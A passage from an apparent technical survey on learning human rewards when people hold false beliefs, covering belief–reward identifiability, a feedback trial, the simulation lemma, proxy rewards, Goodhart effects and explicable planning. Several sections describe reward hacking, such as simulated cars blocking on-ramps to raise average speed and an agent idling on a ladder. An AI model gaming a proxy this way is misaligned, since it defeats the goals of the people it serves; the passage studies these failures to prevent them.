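People manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A learning system would also need some assumptions of this kind. In the walker's case, if we assume that people take the route they think is better, we can rule out the last two rows of the table. Three explanations remain, and the guide should use the shortcut under one of them and the detour under the other two.

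Watching the person in other tasks can then help separate beliefs from wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he does. The two rewards are opposites, and Alice chooses sensibly in both cases. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which reward she has, as long as she still chooses sensibly.

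A different shortcut with no bank beside it would identify a walker who likes long walks, since only they would avoid it. To distinguish a walker who fears a fall from one who dislikes the edge, a researcher could describe two completed walks, one along the bank that ended safely after 4 minutes and one by the detour. The walker who had feared a fall now scores them at −4 and −10 and prefers the shortcut. The walker who dislikes the edge still scores them at −12 and −10 and prefers the detour. This test works only if people judge a walk by how it went. Someone who thinks walking along the bank was reckless, even though it ended safely, may still prefer the detour.

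The researcher could also ask the person how likely they think a slip is. An answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assuming that the person can report the belief and is willing to. That assumption is often weaker than assuming they plan well.

### A trial that changed beliefs and kept the goal fixed

Dandekar and colleagues showed that beliefs about an agent's ability affect people's preferences. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, later tested beliefs about the environment in a randomised trial with 211 participants. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across 6-by-12 grids in which some tiles were holes. They all had the same goal of reaching the cookie without falling into a hole.

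The researchers randomly assigned each participant to maps that showed either dry grass or ice, then randomly gave them one of two instructions. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, and the other described the ground as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not learn from experience which description was true.

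For each map, the researchers computed the best policy on stable ground and on slippery ground, where Elfie had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from a tile next to it. They chose maps on which the two policies took very different routes. After reading the instruction, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the cliff, as a measure of their belief. They then gave three types of feedback in random order, with five scored rounds of each. In the comparison game they chose between two routes, and in the correction game they dragged points on a planned route to change it. In the off-switch game they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped the plan at that point and forced a new one. The feedback score was higher the closer a participant's routes were to those suited to slippery ground.

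Shaheen and colleagues used mediation analysis to divide the instruction's effect on feedback into an indirect part, which passes through the measured belief, and a direct part, which does not. The indirect part is the effect of the instruction on belief multiplied by the effect of belief on feedback. The table gives the effects of the "stable" instruction compared with the "slippery" one, with 95% intervals for the indirect effect.

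| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on belief | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Belief on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The "stable" instruction made a slip seem less likely, which moved feedback almost half a standard deviation towards the routes suited to stable ground (average indirect effect −0.460, 95% interval −0.649 to −0.283). There was no significant difference between grass and ice maps, or between the three types of feedback. Switching from comparisons to corrections would therefore probably not stop false beliefs from affecting the data.

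The direct effects are also substantial, since the measured belief accounts for slightly more than half of the instruction's total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground and did not tell anyone which route to choose. A single five-point rating may also have missed part of what people believed. The trial randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the estimated effect of belief on feedback depends on statistical controls, which included each participant's initial understanding and behaviour.

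Most participants were students, with an average age of 20, and almost all had ties to one university. It was a toy task, and the instructions contrasted more sharply than most real misconceptions would. Seeing Elfie cross safely might have corrected some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let an agent try the action that would prove the user wrong. The trial shows that people's beliefs affect the feedback they give an agent, but it did not measure how wrong a reward learned from that feedback would be.

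### Estimating beliefs and reward

In the walker example, a learner that misjudges the walker's beliefs can infer a reward with the wrong sign. Suppose the learner is given that the shortcut is safe, models the walker as knowing this too, and tries to infer r, the walker's reward for each minute of walking. It scores the shortcut at 4r and the detour at 10r. Since the walker prefers the detour, 10r must be greater than 4r, so r is positive. The learner concludes that the walker enjoys longer walks, although r is −1 in the first row of the table.

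If the learner knew that the walker counted the risk of a fall as a loss of 10, the condition would become 10r > 4r − 10, or r > −1.67. The true value would then fit, but so would every positive value. Accounting for the belief removes the false conclusion, but the learner still needs to observe other choices to narrow r down.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate the reward and the person's beliefs about a robot together, using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of different rewards and beliefs as the person rates the robot's behaviour. They tested the method in simulation and in a study where the robot's appearance gave users a biased idea of it. It recovered users' true preferences, which earlier approaches could misread completely. Zhang, in *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams*, warns that ordinary IRL may even learn the opposite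 of what biased people prefer. Gong and Zhang's method requires assumptions about the starting probabilities and about how rewards and beliefs produce ratings. If two explanations predict the same ratings, no number of ratings will change their relative probability, so the choice between them depends on the starting assumptions.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid some of this difficulty by working in two stages. They assume that the person is noisily rational under the dynamics they believe in:

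$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here T is the dynamics the person believes in, V(s′) is how good they think the next state s′ is, and Q(s,a) is how good they think it is to take action a in state s. In the first stage, the person does tasks whose reward R the researcher knows, and the algorithm looks for the T that makes their actions most probable. In the second stage, it holds that T fixed and infers the unknown reward in a new task.

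The first stage needs several tasks. With only one, the algorithm could explain any action as one the person expected to lead straight to the goal. If the goal moves from task to task, no single belief of that kind fits all the behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some action could really produce, which worked best when the person's mistake was the same everywhere.

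In one simulation, the user had mixed up the movement controls, for example pressing "left" and moving down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the user's reward, but succeeded when given the beliefs estimated in the first stage. Estimating reward and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best explained their actions were those of someone playing a slower game. The researchers then had a program use these estimated beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go and choose the thruster that would take them there. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players' average agreement with "My intended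 actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. This suggests that the estimated beliefs were useful, though nobody could check them against the players' actual beliefs. The researchers tested whether they could recover an unknown reward only in simulation, where they succeeded.

The method has to assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, that the person acts almost optimally on them, and that the researcher knows the real dynamics and the reward in the practice tasks. Knowing the reward in advance lets the researcher separate the person's beliefs from their desires. A researcher can tell a player where to land, but many everyday activities have no practice task in which the person's whole objective is known.

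### What an error in the model of the person costs

Even a careful model of a person will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much such errors affect the inferred reward. They first prove a worst-case result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded set of actions and any model of the person, a real person could behave arbitrarily close to the model, yet the learner would infer a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves unusually only at the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

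They also prove an encouraging result for better-behaved cases. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ the learner's estimate of them. Let D measure how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states the person visits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \Delta_P$$

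The second inequality applies when the model is wrong only about the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and Δ_P is the largest such error for any state and action. |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more sharply on the reward. The first inequality requires that once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, further increases never make it more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

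These bounds can be very loose. Suppose there are four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The learner thinks the person believes there is a 5% chance of slipping, but the person believes slipping is impossible. Δ_P is then 0.1, because the probabilities of slipping and of not slipping are each wrong by 0.05. The second bound on D is 80, but D cannot exceed about 21 in this problem, so the bound rules nothing out. Halving the learner's error about the person's beliefs would lower the bound to 40, which is still too high to rule anything out.

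In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues simulated people with false beliefs about the dynamics and found that small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, and gave the learner models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The learner inferred the reward more accurately when the model contained more of the human policy. The reward in this case was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

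Hong and colleagues could measure how good each model was because they knew where the landing pad was. D compares the model with the person at the true reward, so nobody can calculate it without knowing that reward. Their result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because a better model of a person improves the estimate of what they want, even though behaviour alone does not show which model is better. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the correct model and the data would identify a unique reward. They also measure the error in the reward rather than the harm it does, and they note that some environments can greatly amplify a small error.

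Using the wrong model of a person seems to harm reward inference more than the person's irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested learners that treated every person as noisily rational. It found that this assumption did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality did when the learner's model matched the person. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice another one, and the learner infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good or better. Hong and colleagues report that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to learn the bias from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. Shaheen and colleagues cite *Misspecification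 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) among the work on how mismatches between the assumed model and the person lead standard inverse reinforcement learning to flawed rewards.

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that a learner keep considering a range of possible rewards, because this stops it from drawing firm conclusions from accidental patterns in its data. But she warns that this doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased.

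In the walker example, suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities for r = 1 and r = −1, and assumes that the walker is noisily rational with β = 0.1 and knows the shortcut is safe. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of r = 1 by e^0.6, or about 1.8. After ten detours the learner is 99.8% sure that the walker likes long walks, because it interpreted every detour using the same mistaken assumption about what the walker knows.

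### Means mistaken for ends

As in the box example, a false belief can change what a person wants as a means without changing their ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, vegetables are a terminal goal, something she wants for itself. If she dislikes the taste but chooses them because she believes they are good for her, they are an instrumental goal. An assistant that cannot tell the difference will keep cooking vegetables when she would be happier with a healthy ice cream.

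Common RLHF methods are prone to this confusion, because they assume that people shown two short clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. But someone comparing two chess positions will also think about who is likely to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore score a clip of T steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where r is the reward for each step and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the final state. V depends on the person's beliefs and can be wrong.

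Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge clips this way and the learner leaves out V, the learned reward can capture the person's forecast instead of their goal. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so the person's preference depends only on where each step ends. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant.

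This can be very harmful even when the forecast is correct. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, with reward 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small chance ε at each step of reaching an instrumental state, with reward −1. From there it can go on to the goal, with reward M, before returning to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, always moving on earns an average of about 0.97 a step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1, staying there forever appears to earn 5 a step, while moving on appears to earn about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward waited at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the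 level.

In that environment, the instrumental state is at least on the way to the goal. When the person's beliefs are false, a state they consider instrumental may not lead to the goal at all. Marklund and Van Roy describe someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. This person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learner that wrongly treats V as reward will assign a high reward to the left edge, even though leaving there does not take the robot to the treasure.

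Marklund and Van Roy propose learning r and V separately and giving the agent only r. They prove that this recovers a person's goals, even if the person has false beliefs, as long as people score clips by the formula above and their preferences between clips are consistent with their preferences about the long run. They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reach an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out, as it does when the walker compares two completed trips to the shop. The guarantee fails if people with false beliefs judge each move by how much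 worse it was than the best move they thought available.

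## When a high score under the human's beliefs guarantees a high true score

Suppose a researcher has learned what a person believes and has computed the policy with the highest believed return. The simplest argument for letting an agent follow that policy is that the person is nearly right, so a high score in their model should mean a high score in reality. Whether the argument holds depends on how large the person's errors are and how much they affect the return. In the box example, the person is wrong about only 1 handover in 20, yet they overrate place A by 10 points because a spill carries such a large penalty.

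The simulation lemma makes the argument precise. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for agents that build a model while exploring an unfamiliar environment. The proof doesn't depend on where the model came from, so it also applies to a person's beliefs.

### From an error in the model to an error in the return

Take any fixed policy. Let V(s) be its true return starting from state s, and V_H(s) its believed return. Each is the reward for the current step plus the discounted return from the next state:

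$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s'), \qquad V_H(s) = R_H(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_H(s' \mid s)\, V_H(s')$$

R(s) is the reward the policy earns in s under the true objective, and P(s′|s) is the probability that it leads from s to s′. The subscript H marks the human's version. All rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The lemma assumes two bounds that hold in every state, whatever the policy does there. The true reward and the human's version differ by at most e_R, and the absolute differences between the true probabilities and the human's add up to at most e_T. For example, someone who thinks a 5% risk is zero has an e_T of 0.1.

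Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern proof. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting the same term, splits the gap into three parts:

$$V(s) - V_H(s) = \big[R(s) - R_H(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - P_H(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_H(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - V_H(s')\big]$$

1. The reward part is at most e_R.
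2. In the middle part, V(s′) lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint R_max/(2(1 − γ)) from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. No value is then further from zero than the midpoint, so this part is at most γ e_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The last part is a discounted average of the gaps at the next states, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest gap at any state.

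Δ is therefore at most the sum of these three limits. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_T\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This limits the error in a single policy's score to Δ. The policy that scores best in the human's model can have a true score up to 2Δ below that of the truly best policy, because the human may underrate that policy by Δ and overrate the one they prefer by Δ.

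The table shows the largest possible loss when R_max is 1 and the human is right about the rewards. Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter version of the lemma, which the last column uses.

| γ | e_T | Highest possible return | Loss at most, simulation lemma | Loss at most, tighter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 | 9.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |

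An e_T of 0.02 means the person puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at each step. With γ at 0.9, the policy they rate highest then loses at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. If they misplace 10%, the bound is 18, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10. The person's beliefs must be much more accurate when the agent looks further ahead. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the highest possible return, e_T must be at most 0.011 when γ is 0.9 and 0.001 when γ is 0.99.

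The original lemma is loose because it counts additional misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. The tighter version corrects this, but the possible loss is still large. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that a single policy's error can reach their limit. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step while it works and nothing after it breaks. Its owner thinks it will never break, but it has a 10% chance of breaking at each step. With γ at 0.9, the believed return is 10 and the true return is 5.26.

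### Why accuracy on average is not enough

The lemma requires the human to be nearly right in every state. That is more than any single policy needs, as an exact formula in course notes from WPI (2025), the Worcester Polytechnic Institute, makes clear. For a task of H steps with no discount, where the two models differ only in their dynamics, the gap from the starting state is

$$V - V_H = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(s_i,a_i)}\left[\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s_i,a_i) - P_H(s' \mid s_i,a_i)\big)\, V_{H,i+1}(s')\right]$$

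where V_{H,i+1} is the believed return from step i + 1 onwards. The inner sum is the amount by which the person's wrong forecast of one step misprices it. The average is over the states and actions that the policy really visits, so an error in a place it never goes costs nothing.

The difficulty arises when someone uses the model to choose the policy, because optimisation favours policies that the model overrates. Suppose a robot guide has 100 routes to choose from. The person scores 99 of them correctly, with values spread evenly from 4 to 6. They have never taken the last route and score it at 7, although a washed-out bridge makes it worth 0. Their average error is only 0.07, and a guide that chose at random would take the bad route only 1 time in 100 on average. A guide that maximises believed return takes it every time and earns 0. If the person's only error had been to score one of the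 good routes at 0, the guide would have avoided that route and taken another that was almost as good.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe how sensible objectives fail in this way. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help keep traffic flowing. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with lower commuting time. When the researchers optimised for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving would not have revealed this flaw in the proxy.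 Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove how accurate a learned reward must be to rule out such failures. They average its error over the training data and divide by the true reward's range. A policy's regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible return, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. They call a data distribution D "safe" for an error ε and a regret L if every policy that is optimal for a reward function with an average error of at most ε has regret below L.

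When D gives some probability to every action in every state, a small enough ε always makes it safe. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}} \cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

and Fluri and colleagues show that nobody can improve this condition by more than a factor of √2. The minimum makes it very demanding. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of state and action, the data cover them equally, and L is 0.1. Even in the most favourable environment, the average error must be below about 0.007% of the reward range. Uneven data make the requirement stricter still.

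Fluri and colleagues also prove a converse. If some policy has regret of at least L, and the data give a total probability below ε to everything that policy does, then D is unsafe. The proof changes the true reward only for the states and actions the bad policy visits, giving them the highest reward. This hardly affects the average error, but it makes the bad policy optimal. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common, then every possible D is unsafe. For example, if ε is 0.01 and there are 100 such policies, the data cannot give all of them more than 1% of the probability. Fluri and colleagues think this applies to chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in many styles. One of their examples replaces every space with a cat emoji, and a reward model could rate that style highly without much effect on its training error.

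These theorems are about errors in a reward function, but the formula from WPI shows that errors about the dynamics also matter only where the policy goes. A person's experience therefore plays the same role as training data, and someone who judges a robot's ordinary behaviour very well may still misjudge the behaviour an optimiser finds. The theorems don't show how often this happens, because Fluri and colleagues call a distribution unsafe if even one bad reward function fits it. They expect deep learning to do better than this worst case in many settings.

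### How small an error can be catastrophic

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study agents whose power to optimise grows without limit. They call a proxy "catastrophic" if, in that limit, the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level however the agent optimises. They then look for catastrophic proxies that pass three tests of similarity to human values.

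In a world with finitely many outcomes, a proxy passes the test if it disagrees with the human's values on at most a share β of them. If the human rates no outcome as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows at least one mistake. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The human scores the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that matches the first three scores but gives the collision a 1 is wrong about only one setting, but the agent will choose the collision. The test is easier to rely on when the human rates some outcomes as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about all of those outcomes as well as the worst one, as long as the human's scores take at least three different values.

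Where outcomes vary continuously, the test allows the proxy to be off by more than α with a probability below β. For every human value function, a catastrophic proxy can then pass, no matter how small α and β are. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a thin spike to the human's value function at the worst outcome, so that this outcome scores highest under the proxy. The theorem requires values to change continuously but doesn't limit how fast they change. A limit on how sharply value can differ between similar outcomes would exclude the thinnest spikes, and a strict enough test that sampled every region would then catch the rest.

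The last test concerns a proxy that rises with everything the human cares about but may trade these things off differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant whose owner wants many meals and satisfied customers. An agent that wants both may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. Call a combination of attributes efficient if no attribute can be improved without worsening another. If the set of feasible combinations is bounded, a proxy that passes this test can drive the true value down to some level η or below exactly when the human values some efficient combination at η or less. The result also limits the damage somewhat, because the agent will not waste anything that both it and the owner value.

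All these results prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training or human error is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked proxy is not especially natural, and that they lack the probability distribution over proxies needed to estimate the risk. For a person whose beliefs are nearly right, the results rule out a guarantee based only on how often those beliefs are right, but they do not show that the person's favourite policy is probably bad.

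### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A common reply is that the agent should stay close to behaviour that people already understand. Kearns and Singh's exploring agent uses a strict version of this idea. It counts a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It can then plan as if every other state were a dead end with no reward. Since real rewards in their setting are never negative, the agent can only underestimate a policy's reward, apart from the small error in the known states. In the example of the 100 routes, a guide that scored the unfamiliar route at 0 would choose one worth 6.

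Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows more freedom. Let g_true be the new policy's improvement over the base policy in average true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, and let g_proxy be the same for the proxy. If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

$$g_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

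The χ² term measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. For each state and action, it divides the new policy's frequency by the base policy's and subtracts 1, then averages over what the new policy does. If the new policy only does things that make up half of the base policy's behaviour, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1. With r at 0.9, the formula then guarantees a true improvement once g_proxy exceeds 0.44. If the new policy only does things from the rarest 1% of the base policy's behaviour, χ² is at least 99, and g_proxy must exceed 4.3 for the same guarantee.

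In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) get a stronger guarantee from the same information by planning for the worst true reward that fits the correlation. When r is 0.9, χ² is 1 and g_proxy is 0.9, their formula guarantees an improvement of 0.62, while Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.52.

Whether a policy counts as close to familiar behaviour depends on how one measures the distance. RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's choices and the base policy's. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the base policy in each choice, giving slightly less insulin at a time, and still take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They instead penalise differences between the states that the two policies reach.

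KL divergence also does little to discourage a policy from exploiting rare, extreme errors in the proxy. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the proxy overrates that answer by 10,000 points. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times raises its expected score by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.006, while its χ² divergence is about 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors don't become rare fast enough, a policy can reach any proxy score with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, weakening the KL penalty can make the trained policy arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models whose errors looked light-tailed,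 but they doubt that errors are unrelated to true value in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise concludes that optimising a proxy remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

### What the guarantee costs

Staying close to familiar behaviour can mean giving up most of the possible improvement. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. The "Proxy with penalty" column gives results with their χ² penalty at the strength that worked best.

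| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three environments. In traffic and glucose control, the agent achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would also need another way to choose the penalty's strength.

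Both guarantees based on correlation require that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. Liu and colleagues explain that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be in places the base policy never visits. The requirement rules out useful new behaviour as well as harmful new behaviour. Even within familiar behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists but their formula cannot certify any improvement. Someone must also estimate r by comparing the person's scores with real outcomes over ordinary behaviour. That is possible for a task people have done for years, but not for a new kind of robot, which has no ordinary behaviour to measure.

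Kearns and Singh prove that whenever no policy within the known states is nearly optimal, some policy has a good chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where their agent can learn. This kind of exploration is safer in a simulation than in a kitchen, where the agent could spill a full cup onto nearby wiring.

A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of the options instead of taking the best one. In the 100-route example, a quantilizer choosing among the ten routes with the highest believed returns earns about 5.3 on average, while a maximiser earns 0. If the bridge were sound and the last route really worth 7, the quantilizer would earn about 6.0 and the maximiser 7. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that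 maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, but an agent with limited enough capabilities can use a modest proxy to improve on present conditions.

These precautions are for when nobody has a trustworthy model of the world. If the designers trust the agent's own model, they can use it to score the human's favourite policy directly and reject the policy if the score falls below a safety bound, as Hanni and colleagues do.

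## Meeting expectations subject to a limit on the true loss

A designer who trusts the agent's model could have the agent follow the best policy in that model and ignore what people expect. In the box example, the robot would then use B whenever the cup is full, even while the person is reaching towards A. In explicable planning, the agent instead gives up some return in its own model to behave more as people expect.

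Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* that when a robot behaves unexpectedly, people have to work harder to follow what it is doing, which can reduce productivity, safety and trust. A self-driving car with excellent sensors may be able to change lanes more sharply than a human driver could, but its passenger may find this reckless. The car could explain its behaviour, but people may not have attention to spare for an explanation, and sometimes the car has no way to give one.

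*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) adds that this matters even when a robot and a person have separate tasks, because people can concentrate better on their own work beside a robot they understand. It also describes a robot that has to darken a room and may, if it has trouble moving around, find it easier to break the light bulbs than to close the blinds or switch off the lights. People expect it to use the blinds or the switch, and meeting that expectation also makes up for a penalty missing from the robot's model.

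An explicable planner uses both the human's model and the agent's own, along with a measure of how close the agent's behaviour is to what the human expects. It can't plan in the human's model alone, because the best plan there may be impossible for the agent or far too inefficient.

### Distance between plans

Zhang and colleagues look for the plan π that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

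where π_H is the plan the person expects and α sets how much the distance between the two plans matters. Since nobody can observe π_H directly, they estimate the distance from people's labels. A person goes through a plan one action at a time and says which task each action seems to serve, leaving the label blank if they can't tell. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model trained on these labels then predicts how people would label new plans.

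They tested the method on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the least-effort plan could seem needlessly long. Thirteen people labelled plans for eight towers. The explicable plans averaged 0.98 for explicability, against 0.78 for the least-effort plans, and people rated them 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, against 6.92. In a separate simulation, planning for predictability increased the average number of steps by up to 12%.

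Kulkarni and colleagues write the human's model down explicitly, generate the plans that are best in it, and measure how far the robot's plan is from the nearest of these. One of their measures compares the sets of actions, A(π) and A(π_H), that the two plans contain:

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_H)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_H)|}$$

The action distance is 0 if both plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common, but it ignores order. A plan in which a car moves into the left lane and then signals has an action distance of 0 from one in which it signals first, although people find the late signal inexplicable. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also compare the states that the plans pass through at each step, and the links by which one action makes the next possible. They trained a regression model to predict people's ratings from all three distances.

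The human's model for driving came from asking 20 licensed drivers how a self-driving car should behave. Ten people then rated the explicable plan as more explicable than the lowest-cost plan on each of 13 new driving problems. In seven of them, the explicable plan also had a higher cost. In a second test, the lowest-cost plan for a delivery robot was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while the explicable plan took two trips. People expect the safer plan here because they also worry about a spill, whereas in the box example the person doesn't know that a spill is possible, so expectation and safety conflict.

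### Divergence between distributions over trajectories

These plans assume that each action has a certain result. Gong and Zhang extended explicable planning to uncertain results by comparing trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory τ in reality, and its probability according to the person, are

$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad p_H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

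Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, T is the real dynamics and π the agent's policy, while T_H and π_H are the dynamics the person believes in and the policy they expect. The explicability score is the negative KL divergence between the two distributions. It is 0 if they match exactly and falls as they move apart. Writing it out gives

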